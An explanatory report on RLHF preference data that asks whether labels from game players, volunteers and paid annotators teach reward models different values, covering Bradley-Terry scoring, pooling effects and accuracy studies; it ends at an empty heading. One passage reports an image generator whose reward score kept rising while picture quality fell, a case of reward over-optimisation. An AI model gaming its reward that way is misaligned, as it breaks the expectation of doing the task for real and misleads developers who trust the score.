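# Does preference data gathered for fun teach AI different values than paid annotation?

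## What is preference data, and how could its source change what an AI learns?

Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person chose. AI developers use it to train chatbots and image generators in matters where nobody can write down the right answer, such as how long an explanation should be, whether a joke is welcome, or when to refuse a request. Developers usually start by training a second AI model, called a reward model, to score responses based on the recorded choices. They then train the chatbot or image generator to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

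Each recorded choice is a label, and people make labels for different reasons. Some do it for money, usually under written instructions and quality checks (paid annotation). Others do it without pay, out of curiosity or for free access to a model (volunteer data). Others do it mainly because they enjoy it, perhaps as players of a game (entertainment-driven data). These categories overlap, since many volunteers take part for fun. A label's source includes the people who made it, their incentives, the instructions they received and the interface they used.

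According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular chatbots. But ChatGPT has also shown its users two responses side by side and asked them to choose one, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. It is unclear whether the source of a label matters. *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course lists "Paid vs. volunteer?" among the field's open questions.

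### From a choice to a score

*Lecture 2*, by Lambert, gives a typical preference pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the record stores the prompt, both responses and the choice, but not the reason for it. The chosen response was only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

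Developers collect comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. For example, someone who can't write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better.

The reward model's job is to turn many such comparisons into a score, r, for any response to any prompt. It is commonly a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

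P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

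Training adjusts the model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response already scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and the program adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

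The same formula is also used for images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that it assumes a choice depends only on the individual qualities of the two images, not on how they interact. More importantly here, the formula has a term for each response but none for the person choosing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. If the people in one source want something different from the people in another, the standard reward model cannot represent that difference.

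### How the score steers a chatbot or an image generator

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the chatbot. The system generates several responses, scores them and shows the user the top one. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps ten to thirty responses per prompt and fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-scoring ones, which makes it more likely to produce similar responses.

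Reinforcement learning goes further. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards whatever scored well. Developers normally add a brake. They maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence) and β sets how hard the brake presses. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly. The labels matter just as much there, because a reward is still implicit in the result: *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes it as β times the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become than it was in the starting model.

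In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models. They then trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to score highly on that reward model. When this was the only reward, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. The votes reflected general visual appeal but carried little information about details such as whether a picture included every requested object. After Ban and colleagues added explicit checks for such details, the retrained generator beat the original by 69 points on Arena's rating scale.

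A reward model summarizes people's choices. Training a chatbot to score highly on it amplifies whatever patterns the summary contains, including accidental ones, so a modest difference between two sources of preference data could become a large difference between two chatbots.

### Prompts, responses and choices

"The data came from players" could mean several things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

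Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses, given the prompt) × Pr(choice, given the prompt and the responses)

In plain words, somebody decides what to ask, something generates the candidate responses, and somebody chooses. A source can alter any of these.

The source of preference data affects which prompts it contains. A paid worker instructed to test a chatbot's limits will type different things from someone passing the time on a website. If a source contains no dangerous requests, its labels provide no direct evidence about when to refuse them.

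Two datasets can contain different kinds of responses even when their annotators receive the same instructions. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators were both told to start "values-guided" conversations. The PRISM team drew responses from 21 language models, while the Community Alignment team used a single model and told it to write four candidates with diverse values. As a result, paired responses in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ more in substance, such as whether they are optimistic or critical. Movva and colleagues call such differences a dataset's measurable preferences. If the two responses in each pair are always both secular or both traditional, collecting more labels won't show which kind people prefer.

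The choices are the remaining part of the data, and the only part where fun could change what people prefer. Two groups shown the same pair of responses may choose differently because they have different tastes, because their instructions differ, or because one group is at work and the other is enjoying itself. But changing the prompts or responses will also change what a reward model learns, even if everyone in both sources has identical tastes. Large unpaid and paid datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in what their labels favour, so we can't simply attribute the gap to motive.

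### What "values" means here

The values of a reward model are the features of a response that it consistently scores up or down, such as refusing, joking or taking sides. The matching measure for a dataset is the win-rate change, which is how many percentage points more or less often people choose a response when it has a given feature. In this narrow sense, a reward model that consistently scores refusals down has a value, whether or not the people who labeled the data believe that chatbots should never refuse.

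In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options did badly, with a win-rate change of −34 points. The annotators seem to have marked these responses down for being off-topic rather than out of indifference to the environment. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic in general, including in conversations where it matters, and so end up with a value that hardly any of its annotators hold.

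Some labels may reflect no opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that a recorded choice can be a genuine preference, one formed on the spot, an artefact of the question, or a "non-attitude" from someone who had no view and answered anyway. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't conclude that all labels are suspect, and they accept that people can have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. The problem is worst for contested judgements, which are the ones most naturally described as being about values.

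There is also an older philosophical objection to relying on preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that it isn't obvious an AI should follow the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, since people sometimes want to harm others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to substituting preferences for values at all. Even if both are right, researchers can still test whether two sources of preference data produce reward models that score responses differently, without first settling what human values are.

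Those habits can also come from the language model a reward model is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One prompt was to name, in one word, the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference between the families persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with the same data and settings. So anyone who compares reward models from two sources of labels has to start both from the same base model, to avoid mistaking the base model's effect for that of the labels.

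### Two invented crowds

This example uses invented numbers to show how different choices lead to different behaviour. Suppose crowd A likes jokes a little and dislikes refusals a lot, while crowd B finds jokes irritating and approves of cautious refusals. A user makes a borderline request. Response 1 refuses without a joke, and Response 2 complies and includes one. The weights below are what each feature adds to a response's score.

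| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a joke | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Weight on a refusal | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Score of response 1 (refuses, no joke) | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Score of response 2 (complies, with a joke) | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Lead of response 1 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Share choosing the refusal | 17% | 73% |

The bottom row uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives sigmoid(−1.6) = 0.17 and sigmoid(1.0) = 0.73. A reward model trained on crowd A alone would push a chatbot to comply, and one trained on crowd B alone would push it to refuse.

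If the labels are pooled in equal numbers, the refusal gets 45% of the choices, and the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.2 points below the alternative. A system that always picks the higher-scoring response then never refuses, so crowd B has no effect on what the system does, even though it preferred the refusal by nearly three to one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates the same effect with a narrower split of 51% to 49%, where a model that maximises reward without any constraint gives only the majority's answer.

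At typical settings, the penalty for drifting from the starting model still lets the majority's preference dominate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that when a share p of people prefer a response, the trained model's probability of giving it is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to refuse or comply, and 45% of people prefer that it refuse, the trained chatbot refuses about 12% of the time with β at 0.1 and almost never with β at 0.01.

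A developer who combines two sources makes a decision about values when choosing the mixing ratio. If 60% of the labels come from crowd B instead of 50%, the refusal's share rises from 45% to 51%, and the system goes from never refusing to always refusing, even though no one's preferences have changed. Pooling the labels also hides the conflict between the crowds. A single crowd of nearly indifferent people would produce the same 45% share, and the reward model cannot distinguish that crowd from two crowds with firm and opposite views.

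With more than two responses, pooling can also give the top score to one that neither crowd likes best. Add response 3, which complies without a joke and scores zero with both crowds. Crowd A still prefers the joking answer and crowd B still prefers the refusal. In the pooled labels, however, the plain answer beats the refusal 57% to 43% and the joke 51% to 49%, so it scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which is an old voting rule known as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues observe that this rule rewards broad acceptability and can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That may be a perfectly good compromise, but it results automatically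 from the loss function, and the developer may not know that the crowds disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the standard they were applying. The researchers point to HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators picked the more helpful response for one part and the less harmful response for another. A reward model trained on both parts together receives no information about which standard was used for each choice. A motive such as fun or pay would also be hidden context, unless someone records it and gives it to the model.

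### Accurate labels and different preferences

People who worry about unpaid labels often confuse the concern that players and volunteers are careless with the concern that they want different things than paid annotators do. We can only call a choice careless if there is a standard for judging it wrong. Choosing a response that gets a sum wrong over one that gets it right is a mistake, but there is no such standard for whether someone should enjoy a joke.

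Disagreement between annotators is poor evidence of error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors on which people could reasonably differ, such as length, complexity and how to read an ambiguous prompt. Yet the reward models they trained favored one response about as strongly in divisive pairs as in pairs on which everyone agreed.

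The same label can be an error or useful information, depending on why the developer asked for it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may stand in for the designers, in which case a label is wrong whenever the designers would have chosen differently. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority as representatives of the public, so that their decision counts because they made it. For example, a player might vote for the funny response when the guidelines call for the serious one. That vote is a mistake if the player is standing in for the designers, but it is still good evidence of what players like.

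Random errors also shrink the gap between two responses' scores without reversing it, as a difference in preference can. If a third of crowd A's labels were coin flips, its share for the refusal would rise from 17% to 28%, still clearly against refusing. Carelessness that follows a pattern is a worse problem because it can look like a preference. Somebody who always clicks the longer response without reading it leaves the same labels as somebody who prefers longer responses.

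Even random error is no longer harmless once sources are mixed. If we pool the half-attentive version of crowd A with crowd B, in equal numbers as before, the refusal's share is 50.5%. The system now always refuses, although nobody's preferences have changed, because crowd A answered less carefully and so had less influence on the result.

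## How are preferences collected in games, volunteer apps and paid work?

Someone who labels pictures to earn currency in a mobile game has a different task from someone who typed a prompt because they wanted the picture, even if both click on one of two images. Data sources also differ in whose labels they discard.

### Games

In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) showed that people would label pictures for fun. They put their ESP game online in August 2003, when image search engines needed picture descriptions that computers couldn't yet write. The game pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. They can't communicate, and they score points once both have typed the same word. A round lasts two and a half minutes and includes up to 15 images.

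Players are told only to "think like each other", not to describe the image. Since the image is all the two players have in common, the easiest way to match is to type something about it. The word they agree on becomes a label. Later pairs who see the same image can't use that word, so they have to find a more specific one.

In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced nearly 1.3 million labels, and 33 of them played more than 1,000 rounds each. A Science News reporter found it hard to stop and hoped to climb the list of top players. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

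Von Ahn and Dabbish guarded against cheating by pairing players at random and never pairing two from the same internet address. If a large group agreed to type "a" for every image, matches would suddenly come much faster, and the operators could then replace live partners with recordings of earlier games. Fifteen outside raters judged 85% of the labels they saw useful for describing the image to someone who couldn't see it, and fewer than 2% unrelated to it.

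These labels aren't preference data, and the scoring rule would be a bad way to collect preferences because it rewards players for predicting a stranger's answer. If players scored by choosing the same chatbot response as a stranger, anyone with an unusual sense of humour would do better to hide it. The Moral Machine, a later web game about whom a self-driving car should spare, did ask players for their own judgement, but about accidents rather than AI responses.

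The GameLabel-10K dataset (Zhou, 2024) contains game players' choices between AI-generated images. Many free mobile games offer "reward advertisements", which players can choose to watch for in-game currency. Zhou worked with the developer of Armchair Commander, a strategy game about historical wars, to replace the advertisement with a labelling task.

A slideshow first told players to select the image that best matched the prompt and explained that a study would use their labels. Players then saw a prompt with two images and had to pick one, doing five pairs at a time. Zhou had tried letting players declare a tie, but some chose it by default, even when one image was clearly better. Showing four images at once didn't work either, because on a phone screen players couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

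The prompts came from a public collection of 100,000. Zhou removed every prompt that contained a word from a list of inappropriate terms, then used the image generator Flux-Schnell to make two images for each of the roughly 30,000 that remained. The filter was a sensible precaution in a game, but it probably removed many of the prompts on which people's values would differ most.

To catch careless players, Zhou mixed in control pairs, which had a right answer because one image came from the prompt shown and the other from an entirely different prompt. New players saw mostly control pairs, and those who did well gradually saw fewer. Players who did badly permanently lost access to the labelling task and went back to watching advertisements. How much currency players earned also depended on their accuracy on these pairs.

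Over three weeks, 188 players gave more than 16,000 answers. About 6,000 of these were on control pairs, which left just under 10,000 labels on about 6,800 ordinary pairs. The experiment cost about $8 in lost advertising revenue, or a twentieth of a cent per answer, not counting any sales the developer lost by giving currency away.

Sixteen players gave nearly half of the labels, and one labelled over 2,000 images, so the data would largely reflect what those sixteen people like. The average player got 74% of the control pairs right, but the average label came from someone with 83% accuracy, because weaker players were eliminated early and gave fewer labels. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the prompts closely, and found that they struggled with obscure celebrities, historical figures and art styles.

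Zhou revised the paper in October 2024 and reported training Flux-Schnell further on the images that players had chosen. Judging by example images, the retrained model followed prompts better, but Zhou gave no scores. Image quality fell by about as much as it did when Zhou trained the model on its own images, which suggests that retraining on generated images caused the drop, not the players' labels. The results are weak evidence that the players' choices taught the model anything, because Zhou trained it only on the winning images and reported no comparison with a model trained on the losing ones.

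Zhou focused on image quality and prompt adherence, and did not test the labels for values. Many values would be hard to find in the labels anyway, because players earned currency for picking the image that matched the prompt. Anyone who picked the funnier image instead in a control pair missed that reward.

### Volunteer websites

Arena, the voting website whose data Ban and colleagues used to train an image generator, opened in April 2023. According to *Arena (AI platform)*, it was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. The basic procedure has hardly changed. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in November 2026, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models chosen by the site, and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and picks a new pair for the next prompt. In the period that *AI Isn't Getting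 Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) covers, visitors could also vote for a tie or declare both responses bad.

Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them. These votes don't affect the public rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, but the site still collects them for research.

Arena doesn't give voters guidelines on what makes a response better. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted voting to be easy and thought it would be difficult to get so many people to apply one standard. A visitor who wants a laugh therefore uses the same buttons as one who wants working code, and the vote doesn't record what the visitor wanted.

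People visit Arena for several reasons. Chiang and colleagues offered more than 50 models for free to encourage participation, and Arena still advertises free access to top models on its home page. Visitors can also try unreleased models, which appear under codenames. Some may want to influence the technology. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, and voting spiked when the site added models or updated its rankings. That seems more like curiosity about AI than wanting entertainment, though the two may not differ much for a hobbyist.

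The votes are now worth a lot of money. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of them with developers. It also sells evaluations to companies, a business that had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Voters still get free access in return.

Arena can't easily use control pairs, because visitors write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues instead proposed a statistical test that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It adds up

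M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + …)

where each p is roughly the share of earlier voters who favoured the second model at least as strongly as this user did. If a user votes for the second model when only 5% of earlier voters did, p is about 0.05 and the vote adds 6 to the total. If 80% of them did, it adds less than half a point. The test flags a user whose total is too high for the number of votes cast. It checks at five random moments within the first 100 votes, so that cheats can't time their behaviour.

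Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. But by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and the test reveals little about someone who votes three times. It also can't distinguish bad faith from unusual taste, so a person who honestly prefers the model that most visitors dislike will look anomalous. A control pair only catches people who get an answer wrong.

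Other sites use simpler safeguards. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, requires voters to have an account at least 30 days old and to listen to enough of each clip before choosing, according to the rules in *Voting*.

Pick-a-Pic, an image dataset from 2023, also relied on unpaid users. Zhou writes that Kirstain and colleagues gathered it from many users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, who wrote prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. These users had a reason to care whether the picture was what they had in mind, unlike the Armchair Commander players, who judged images for somebody else's prompt.

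OpenAssistant, also from 2023, appealed to volunteers through a cause, described in its paper's subtitle as "democratizing large language model alignment". The volunteers both wrote and judged chatbot-style replies. Chiang and colleagues count 13,500 contributors and 35 languages, though most of the data is in English and Spanish. People who volunteer to build an open chatbot may well be more diligent than people who are passing the time, and may have stronger opinions about how a chatbot should behave. Both groups are unpaid, so comparing paid with unpaid data would treat them as one group.

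Reddit users also vote without pay, but everyone can see the running score. Chatbot companies can collect labels without votes by using engagement signals, such as whether a user replies or stays in a chat.

### Questions inside phone apps

Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, shows people short tasks inside mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a paper from Rapidata, describes how the company gathered more than 2 million votes on AI-generated images in a few days from 144,292 people in 145 countries, or about 15 votes per person. Each session has at most three tasks and takes about 12 to 15 seconds.

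Each Rapidata task shows two images and asks which one people prefer, which is more plausible and has fewer odd-looking things in it, or which better fits a caption. People see the prompt only when answering the caption question, so their preference votes don't reflect whether the generator followed instructions. GameLabel-10K puts more emphasis on whether the image matches the prompt. A beautiful image that doesn't match its prompt could therefore win the preference vote on Rapidata but lose in Armchair Commander, even if the same person judged it both times.

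Rapidata makes anyone who answers faster than a minimum time wait five seconds before continuing. It also mixes in tasks with an obvious answer, and people who fail them may lose the right to contribute.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen don't say what people receive for answering, so it's unclear whether to call these labels volunteer data, paid annotation or something in between. The vote records don't settle it. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), which uses a large set of Rapidata votes, notes that they include at most the voter's country and language and a reliability score. About half carry no information about the voter. Without an identifier, researchers can't check whether two votes came from the same person, let alone why that person answered.

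### Paid annotation

Paid work takes varied forms. To build HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, Anthropic recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the freelancing site Upwork. It largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They produced 169,352 comparisons, all in English.

Very few people made these comparisons. Chiang and colleagues count 143 annotators, while Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115. By either count, the average annotator made well over a thousand comparisons, about 400 to 550 times as many as the average Arena voter. The public data doesn't record who made which choice, so it is impossible to tell whether a few people with firm views account for a pattern in it.

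PRISM recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The typical participant had six conversations and made 19 comparisons. Each conversation began with responses from several of the 21 models and continued with whichever model the participant had preferred at the start. PRISM also asked for comments at the end. One participant complained that the chatbot hadn't asked any questions, since "a conversation is a back and forth". A click alone wouldn't have explained this preference about how a chatbot should behave.

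For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's education and country. Annotators completed training and attention tests. They chose among four responses to either a set prompt or one they had written, then continued the conversation for another one to three turns. They also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, and human reviewers audited the explanations, which would make random clicking harder to hide than in a quick vote.

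Although the annotators were well paid and closely checked, their instructions asked for their own opinions, in wording borrowed from PRISM, and gave them no scoring guide. So they had about as much freedom as Arena's voters to decide what "better" means.

*ImageReward* (2023), an image dataset, gave annotators much more guidance on what to look for. Its developers recruited them through a professional annotation company, and most had at least some college education. Annotators first categorised the prompt and flagged any problems with it. They then rated each image on how well it matched the prompt, how realistic and well made it was, and whether it was harmless. Finally, they ranked the images by preference. They produced 136,892 compared pairs in two months.

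People who have just rated a set of images for harmlessness are likely to have harm in mind when ranking them. Neither the slideshow in Armchair Commander nor any of Rapidata's three questions mentions harm. A reward model trained on *ImageReward*'s rankings might therefore score disturbing images lower than one trained on players' labels, even if the same people had produced both. Researchers could easily mistake this difference for an effect of pay.

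### When play is paid and work is fun

Labelling for GameLabel-10K was much like piecework, so it is hard to call it unpaid. Players earned more in-game currency for accurate work and lost the job if their work was bad, although the currency was worthless outside the game. They enjoyed the game, Armchair Commander, but not necessarily the labelling, which was an alternative to watching an advertisement. The ESP game is a much better example of data gathered for fun.

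An earlier experiment, *TruEyes* (Sudar, Froehlich and Alt, 2022), makes the distinction even less clear. It also put labelling tasks where a mobile game would normally show advertisements. In one version, players who had just lost could label images in return for five bonus points and the chance to carry on. Of 100 players, 28 never took the offer. In another version, players had to label images before they could return to the game, and got nothing for it.

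But everyone in the experiment, including the players, was a Mechanical Turk worker. Sudar and colleagues paid them to take part, with an extra 50 cents for installing the game. The experiment can therefore show how the same kind of worker labels in a game and in an ordinary web browser, but not how people label when they came to play. Paid workers can still enjoy the tasks. When the researchers asked players for comments on the labelling, 20 of them described it as interesting and engaging.

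Free access to a model is also a kind of payment. A programmer who uses Arena to avoid a subscription saves money, and may see voting as a small chore between answers. Another visitor may spend an hour giving the models absurd riddles for fun.

The table compares the sources for which the number of labels per person is known. The figures are averages, except those for PRISM and Community Alignment, which are medians. The GameLabel-10K figure includes control pairs.

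| Source | What people choose | What they get | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP game | A word that a stranger will also type | Points and a place in the rankings | 93 |
| GameLabel-10K | The image that best matches a prompt | In-game currency, depending on accuracy | 87 |
| Arena | The better response to their own prompt | Free use of the models | 3 |
| Rapidata | The image that they prefer, that looks more plausible or that fits a caption | Not stated | 15 |
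| HH-RLHF | The more helpful or less harmful response | Money | 1,200–1,500 |
| PRISM | The response they prefer, in conversations they start | £9 an hour | 19 |
| Community Alignment | The response they prefer out of four | $28–90 an hour | 67 |

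## Do players and volunteers label as accurately as paid workers?

Players and volunteers usually label as accurately as paid workers, or at least the ones who stay do. On tasks with right answers, unpaid people have matched or beaten paid workers in most head-to-head comparisons, though paid workers did better by about six percentage points in a 2026 test. Accuracy matters here because carelessness could make unpaid labels differ from paid ones even if everybody wanted the same things from AI.

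### Players against paid workers

*To Play or Not to Play* (Krause and Kizilcec, 2015) compared 1,075 players with 187 paid workers on two tasks. The simple task was to type a word for a picture, and the complex one was to read a short text and write a question that it answered. Players found the tasks as games on two gaming websites, while the workers came from CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers earned one cent per picture or 15 cents per question, which Krause and Kizilcec expected to come to about $7 an hour.

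Game players usually learn at once how well they are doing, and paid workers usually don't. Krause and Kizilcec therefore gave the workers instant feedback too. Workers could collect their pay only if an automatic estimate of the quality of their work was high enough, though they could revise their answers.

Judges then rated 2,000 of the responses from 0 to 1 without knowing who had written them. On the complex task, players averaged 0.92 and paid workers 0.78. The paper reports a t-value of 1.21 for this comparison, which would normally mean no significant difference, but its means and standard deviations imply about 4.3, so the difference is probably real. On the simple task there was no significant difference, although the paper reports means of 0.92 for players and 0.96 for workers in one place, and 0.96 and 0.98 in another.

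It is less clear that fun caused the gap. Krause and Kizilcec suggest that self-selection could explain it. Players could leave a game they disliked or skip a text that didn't interest them, whereas pay gave bored workers a reason to continue. Over ten days the picture game attracted 837 players and the question game only 238, though players rated the two games similarly. Krause and Kizilcec analysed 50 people from each group, all of whom had given at least ten responses, which excluded anyone who tried the question game and quickly gave up.

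In *Validating and Extending Semantic Knowledge Bases using Video Games with a Purpose*, Vannella, Jurgens and colleagues (2014) came closer to isolating the effect of money by releasing the same games with and without prizes. In Infection, a zombie shooter, the player shouts a word, such as "medicine". Healthy humans shout back a related word ("radiology"), infected ones shout back an unrelated word ("longitude"), and the player must shoot the infected. In The Knowledge Towers, a role-playing game, the player keeps pictures of a given concept and throws away the rest. Each decision labels a link between two words, or between a word and a picture, as valid or invalid.

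The five top-ranked players in the prize version of each game shared $75 in gift cards, while the top players in the other version were promised only a mention in the paper. CrowdFlower workers judged the same links for five cents per ten questions. The table shows how often each group's majority verdict matched the verdict of annotators who could look things up.

| Who labelled | Valid links accepted | Invalid links rejected | All links judged correctly |
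|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Towers players, no prizes | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Knowledge Towers players, prizes | 69.0% | 92.1% | 74.0% |
| Paid workers, same pictures | 59.5% | 93.7% | 66.2% |
| Infection players, no prizes | 67.8% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Infection players, prizes | 69.1% | 54.8% | 61.1% |
| Paid workers, same words | 16.9% | 96.4% | 59.6% |

The players without prizes did best in both games. But Vannella and colleagues advertised the two versions to different online groups instead of assigning players at random, so the prizes may have attracted different people. The prizes also went to high scorers, and in Infection players earned part of their score by killing zombies. Only one in ten of the paid workers' questions had a known answer, compared with half of the items in the games, so careless paid work was harder to detect.

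Paid workers judging word links rejected nearly all of them and so missed 83% of the valid ones, yet their overall accuracy was only 8.5 points below that of the unpaid players. Two groups can therefore have similar accuracy but very different patterns of error, which a reward model would learn.

### How the method of payment changes the errors

In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) paid Mechanical Turk workers under three schemes to do a task that volunteers were already doing on Planet Hunters. Volunteers on this science website look at graphs of a star's brightness and mark the brief dips that a passing planet would cause. Astronomers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so the right answers were known.

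The 356 workers earned money per mark, per graph or per minute, and none of the schemes rewarded accuracy. In a pilot, workers paid per mark marked dips so quickly that they made nearly $11 an hour. Mao and colleagues then adjusted the rates so that all three schemes paid roughly $5 an hour.

| Group | Marks per graph | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
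| Volunteers | 1.25 | 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid per mark | 1.90 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Paid per graph | 1.38 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid per minute | 1.35 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

The volunteers' time may include extra questions on the original website, so it isn't comparable with the workers' time. Workers paid per mark marked too many dips, while those paid per graph rushed and missed the most. Workers paid per minute were slower and more often right. The volunteers' accuracy was in the same range as the workers'. On the hardest graphs, their marks were right more often than those of workers paid per mark or per graph, but on the easiest graphs they did worse than workers paid per graph or per minute.

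So "paid" covers more than one condition, and any comparison with unpaid labels depends on which paid workers it uses. Before the experiment, Mao and colleagues had also wondered whether someone earning money per mark might honestly see more dips in an ambiguous graph. The results are consistent with that idea, but also with deliberate guessing. If pay can bias an honest judgement about a graph, it could presumably bias one about a chatbot's response.

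Money also made some workers cautious. When Mao and colleagues asked workers why they had stopped, many said they worried about the quality of their work. One wrote, "I wasn't sure if I was doing a good job or not." Customers on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work. The worker then loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating, which can limit access to other tasks. Very few said they had stopped because they had reached a target for time or earnings.

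The amount of pay seems to matter less than what it rewards. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009) in which a higher rate per task got people to do more tasks but not do them better, and another by Harris (2011) in which bonuses and penalties for accuracy improved quality. But in work by Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), quality rose after a raise partway through a session and fell after a cut.

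A flat fee gives workers hardly any reason to be careful, and in one project that paid this way, workers labelled less accurately than volunteers. Healthy Gulf, an environmental group, asked people to look for signs of wetland loss or restoration in aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022) found that the volunteers' majority verdict agreed with experts on 89.6% of images, against 70.4% for Mechanical Turk workers. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 67.1%. The workers received $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled or how accurately.

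The much larger number of volunteers explains little of the gap. When Gandhi and colleagues reduced the number of volunteer votes to match the workers', the volunteers' accuracy was still 86.5%. Commitment to the cause doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Among volunteers who answered a survey, members of Healthy Gulf and non-members were equally accurate, at 79.0%. Gandhi and colleagues describe their work as a retrospective analysis, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

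### Phone users, paid panels and chatbots

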